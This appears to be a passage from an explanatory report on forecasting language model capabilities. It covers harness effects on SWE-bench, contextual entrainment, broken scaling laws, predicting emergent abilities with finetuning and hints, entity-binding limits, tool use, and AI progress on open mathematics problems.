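The same model can score very differently depending on the software around it. Pimpale and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a simple set of tools, and it solved about 33 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software. The best public system that used the same model solved 62 percent. For January 2026, Pimpale and colleagues forecast a similar gap, with simple systems at 54 percent and the best ones at 87 percent.

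*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) addresses a similar problem: models trained with about the same computation differ widely after post-training. It estimates the upper boundary of performance at each level of computation instead of an average. The boundary is better for forecasting whether any model of a given size could do a task, but forecasting how a particular model will do also requires knowing how far below the boundary it is likely to fall.

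Test questions also usually contain fewer mistakes and less clutter than the text a model processes in practice. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured how strongly such flaws affect models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. They put a distracting text before a factual question, such as one asking for the capital of Germany. The distracting text could be a false statement that the capital is Munich, a true sentence about Paris, or just the word "Calculator". They measured how much it raised the distracting word's logit, the score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. They call this effect contextual entrainment and found that it follows a power law in model size.

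| Text before the question | Rise in logit, 111 million parameters | Rise in logit, 13 billion parameters | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | 9.69 | 2.30 | −0.33 |
| True and related statement | 7.06 | 3.90 | −0.14 |
| Random word | 0.82 | 1.97 | +0.22 |

Adding 1 to a word's logit makes it 2.7 times as likely relative to words whose logits stay the same. The false statement therefore made "Munich" about 16,000 times as likely in the smallest model but only 10 times in the largest. The random word became 2.3 times as likely in the smallest model and 7 times in the largest. True but irrelevant sentences also had more effect in larger models, with an exponent of 0.09. The Pythia family showed the same four trends.

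Larger models got better at resisting false context and worse at ignoring irrelevant words. An average over all kinds of context would have hidden this difference. The result may not apply to today's assistants, since both families are older and lack the extra training that assistants receive. The table also does not show how often the distraction led to a wrong answer, because Kukreja and colleagues measured logits. At an order desk, a larger model of this kind might cope better with a colleague's mistaken note but worse with stray text pasted into an order.

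### Data from before a break

Forecasting is hardest when a larger model is expected to do something that no smaller model does. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, describe sudden changes with a power law whose slope changes at one or more breaks. With one break, the formula is

y = a + b × x^(−c0) × [1 + (x / d)^(1/f)]^(−c1 × f)

where y is a measure of error and x is the quantity that grows, such as model size or the amount of training data. The break is at x = d. The constant c1 determines how much steeper the curve becomes after the break, and a small f makes the change sharp. The constants a, b and c0 describe the curve before it.

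When x is well below d, x/d raised to a high power is nearly zero. The factor in square brackets is then almost exactly 1 whatever the value of c1, so measurements there contain almost no information about the slope after the break. The table compares two curves that differ only in c1, with f set to 0.1.

| Size | Last factor when c1 = 1 | Last factor when c1 = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the size at the break | 0.9999 | 0.9995 |
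| At the break | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| Twice the size at the break | 0.50 | 0.03 |

At half the break size, a forecaster would have to detect a difference of 0.04 percent to tell the curves apart. Real measurements are far too noisy for this, since repeated training runs often differ by much more. At twice the break size, however, one factor is 16 times the other.

Caballero and colleagues tested the limits of extrapolation on a small transformer that learned to add four-digit numbers. Its scaling curve had a sharp break at around 415 training examples. They averaged more than 1,000 runs at each amount of data, but could extrapolate accurately only when they included runs with at least 720 examples. Even in a noiseless simulation, they needed data from about 415 examples. The same mathematics applies to model size. A forecaster whose data already included one sharp break would still be unable to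 predict a second one far beyond that data.

The formula works well once the data includes the break. It extrapolated more accurately than four simpler formulas on 15 of 20 language tasks. But a plain power law did slightly better on questions about facts from Wikidata, which fits other evidence that average recall over many facts improves smoothly.

### Detecting progress early

Other researchers argue that small models usually show some sign of an ability before the break, and that a more sensitive measure can detect it. Partial credit is the simplest such measure, but it does not always work. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell et al., 2024) found that even the probability of the right answer stayed flat and then rose on the MMLU and CommonsenseQA benchmarks.

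They therefore tried to move the break. When they trained small models further on examples of a task, the ability appeared in weaker models than before, and more examples moved it further. They fitted

E = k × (log D)^α + C

where E is the pretraining loss at which scores begin to rise, D is the number of examples, and k, α and C are fitted constants. To predict when an ordinary model would begin to succeed, they set D to the handful of examples in a normal prompt.

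Models with only 3 billion parameters were enough to predict the loss at which models begin to succeed to within 0.1 nats on all four tasks tested. That margin is fairly generous, since the Hoffmann formula implies that going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters lowers loss by only about 0.19 nats. Predictions were successful using models trained with up to 4.3 times less computation than the first successful model on MMLU and 3.9 times less on GSM8K, but only 2.3 and 1.9 times less on the other two tasks.

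Snell and colleagues also estimated that a larger Llama 2 would start to succeed on APPS, a difficult programming test, at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 billion to 500 billion. Llama 2 70B solved only 0.16 percent of the problems. Nobody can check the estimate, because Meta did not release a Llama 2 model of that size.

Van Adrichem and colleagues got much further ahead by giving models hints. They showed a model part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words hidden, and increased the amount in small steps. A model that could solve almost nothing alone might solve some problems with half the solution. Leaving out the adjustments for a minimum and maximum score, their law is

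accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β1 × C + β2 × H + β3)))

where C is the logarithm of training computation, H is the size of the hint, and the three β values are fitted constants. Suppose β1 is 2 for each tenfold increase in computation and β2 is 4 for a complete solution. Half a solution then helps as much as ten times the computation. Once the researchers have fitted the law to small models with hints, they set H to zero and C to the planned computation.

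For the Delphi models, the hints came instead from a stronger model that had seen the solution and influenced the choice of each token. The small models used for the fit were trained with at most 10^20 operations and scored around 2 percent or less without hints. The law fitted to them predicted the GSM8K score of the largest model, which used 1,000 times as much computation, to within 3 points. An ordinary logistic curve fitted to the same small models was wrong by 13 points. Across several model families and three tests, hints reduced the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3.

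These results are the best reason to think that researchers can anticipate some apparently sudden abilities. They are consistent with Caballero's argument, which concerns data from only one side of a break. Hints and extra training move the break to smaller models, which gives researchers data from the other side. The forecast depends on the break moving regularly as researchers reduce the hints and extra training to zero.

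The method needs a verified solution to every problem, and the most successful version also needs a stronger model that uses the same tokens. It is also sensitive to noise. When van Adrichem and colleagues used only one training run for each amount of computation in the original Delphi series, the average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. Delphi was also the only one of their five families designed for studying scale.

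Entity tracking would suit this approach because a program can generate the correct state after every event. In a text where the contents of boxes change 12 times, researchers could tell a model the contents after the tenth change, then after the eighth, and so on back to the beginning. If accuracy changed smoothly, they could estimate how large a model must be to follow all 12 changes without help. The forecast would still cover only a task that someone had thought to test.

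### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Even a reliable forecast of entity handling would only partly answer the company's question. To run the order desk from memory, the model has to avoid mixing up customers, or it will send out the wrong goods. It also has to apply changes in the right order and decide when to refuse a refund.

Suppose a model avoids confusing customers on 99 percent of days, applies every change correctly on 90 percent, and handles all the refunds sensibly on 30 percent. If the job requires all three, the model can't succeed on more than 30 percent of days, even if the first figure rises to 99.9 percent. A clear shortage of binding capacity is therefore a good reason to predict failure, but ample capacity is only weak evidence of success.

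Claude Sonnet 4.5 recalled facts perfectly from very long lists, while the agents in LongDS-Bench became far less accurate late in a long data analysis. This suggests that recall from a long text and competence at a long task need separate forecasts, although the comparison is loose because the tests used different models.

Correlations between tests don't show which abilities are necessary. Ruan and colleagues found that programming scores were particularly useful for predicting how well models act as agents. Programming skill may make agents succeed, or developers who train on a lot of code may also do other things that help. A forecast based on the correlation could fail if a developer improved programming scores in some new way.

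### Retrieval, notes and tools

A condition that is necessary for a model working alone may not be necessary for a model with tools. A clerk can run an order desk without memorising 200 orders by writing them down, and a model can do the same with a database. The model writes a query containing a customer's name, a program finds the record and adds it to the model's input, and the model answers from that text. Its weights don't need to contain the order, and it only has to keep a few details apart at a time.

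Facts take little space to store in a database. By the earlier estimate, a language model would need about 200 billion parameters to store all 15 billion facts in Wikidata, at 2 bits per parameter. If a database used 27 bits for each fact's subject, 27 for its object and 10 for the relation between them, the same facts would take about 120 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. A model with a search engine can look facts up instead of storing them in its parameters, so the forecast that models would need 10^18 parameters to answer rare questions would have mattered little for such a model, even if the forecast had been right.

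Retrieval has its own difficulties. The model has to search when it needs a fact, and search for the right entity, which is hard if two customers have the same name. It also has to use the right part of the results. If a search returns 50 passages about similar customers, the model again has to keep many bindings apart. The results of Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models may benefit more from relevant passages but also be more affected by irrelevant ones, so search quality still matters as models grow.

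A model can get around its capacity limit by taking notes, but it must then update them reliably. Suppose a model keeps a table of orders and rewrites one row after each change. If it makes each update correctly 99.9 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it has a 37 percent chance of making 1,000 updates without a mistake. A program that edits the table can eliminate copying errors, but the model still has to give it the right instruction.

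Entity scaling laws measured without tools can greatly underestimate what a system with tools will do. They are still useful when a model must answer from memory, or when it must connect facts that it would not look up.

### Open problems in mathematics

Recent results in mathematics show that forecasts from earlier curves could miss a lot. In December 2026, djbinder's LessWrong post *Quantifying the mathocalypse* counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. The most resolved in any earlier year was four.

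The forecasting studies described here did not predict this. Pimpale's team forecast scores in software engineering, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. The hardest questions van Adrichem's team used have known answers, which their method requires. An open problem has no known solution to use as a hint, and every model scores zero on it until one succeeds.

A forecaster who extended the curves for mathematics benchmarks would have correctly predicted that models would keep improving. But a score near 100 percent on problems that people have already solved does not show how much harder a problem the model could solve. The number of open problems that models have resolved depends partly on how many attempts people paid for and how they checked the proofs.

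Pimpale and colleagues fitted their curves almost entirely to models that had improved through pretraining. Their most relevant caveat was that a new approach, in which models learn to use more computation for reasoning before they answer, could make progress faster than they forecast.

Entity laws were even less informative. A long proof introduces many objects and conditions, which a model probably has to keep apart or write down. The laws for stored facts and bindings describe some of the resources a model can use for a proof, but they don't estimate its chance of finding one. They would have made the same predictions if AI had solved none of these problems.

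### Forecasts that entity laws support

Entity laws do support some narrower forecasts. All rows below except the last are for a tenfold increase in parameters within one model family, without search or other tools.

| What is forecast | Expected change | Evidence and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored in the weights | About 10 times as many bits | Models with up to 500 million parameters; the training data must contain ten times as much factual information, with as many exposures to each fact |
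| Quality of recalled scholarly references | Up by 0.22 to 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1 | Dense models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters; smaller gains near either end of the scale |
| Number of simultaneous bindings | 4.7 to 18 times as many | Models with 125 million to 2.8 billion parameters; recall at half its single-binding level, with no distracting text |
| Choosing the right continuation of a short story | Odds of being right multiplied by 2.3 to 2.7 | Pythia and OLMo 2; models already well above chance |
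| Following updates that depend on earlier ones | Twice as many updates for about five more layers | Transformers with 6 to 24 layers, trained on the task and answering without written steps |

The range for bindings comes from a 95 percent confidence interval for the exponent, while the ranges for scholarly references and short stories show only the spread between the families tested. A prediction interval for a single new model would be wider than any of these ranges.

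The forecast for stored facts is the safest to extend to larger models, because several independent studies found that capacity grows linearly with parameter count. At 1 to 2 bits per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters could hold 100 billion to 200 billion bits, and one with a trillion could hold 1 trillion to 2 trillion. We can't predict from capacity alone which facts a model will learn. Inferring a model's size from its knowledge is much less certain, as the estimates for GPT-5.5 showed.

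The forecast for bindings should stop at about 3 billion parameters, because the larger Pythia models did not continue the trend. A company planning a bigger model would learn more by testing whether its current models reach the reliability the job requires on text with 50, 100 and 200 orders and realistic clutter.

The forecast for dependent updates varies with how the company makes its model ten times larger. Widening it might help very little, while adding layers could help much more if training teaches the model to use them.
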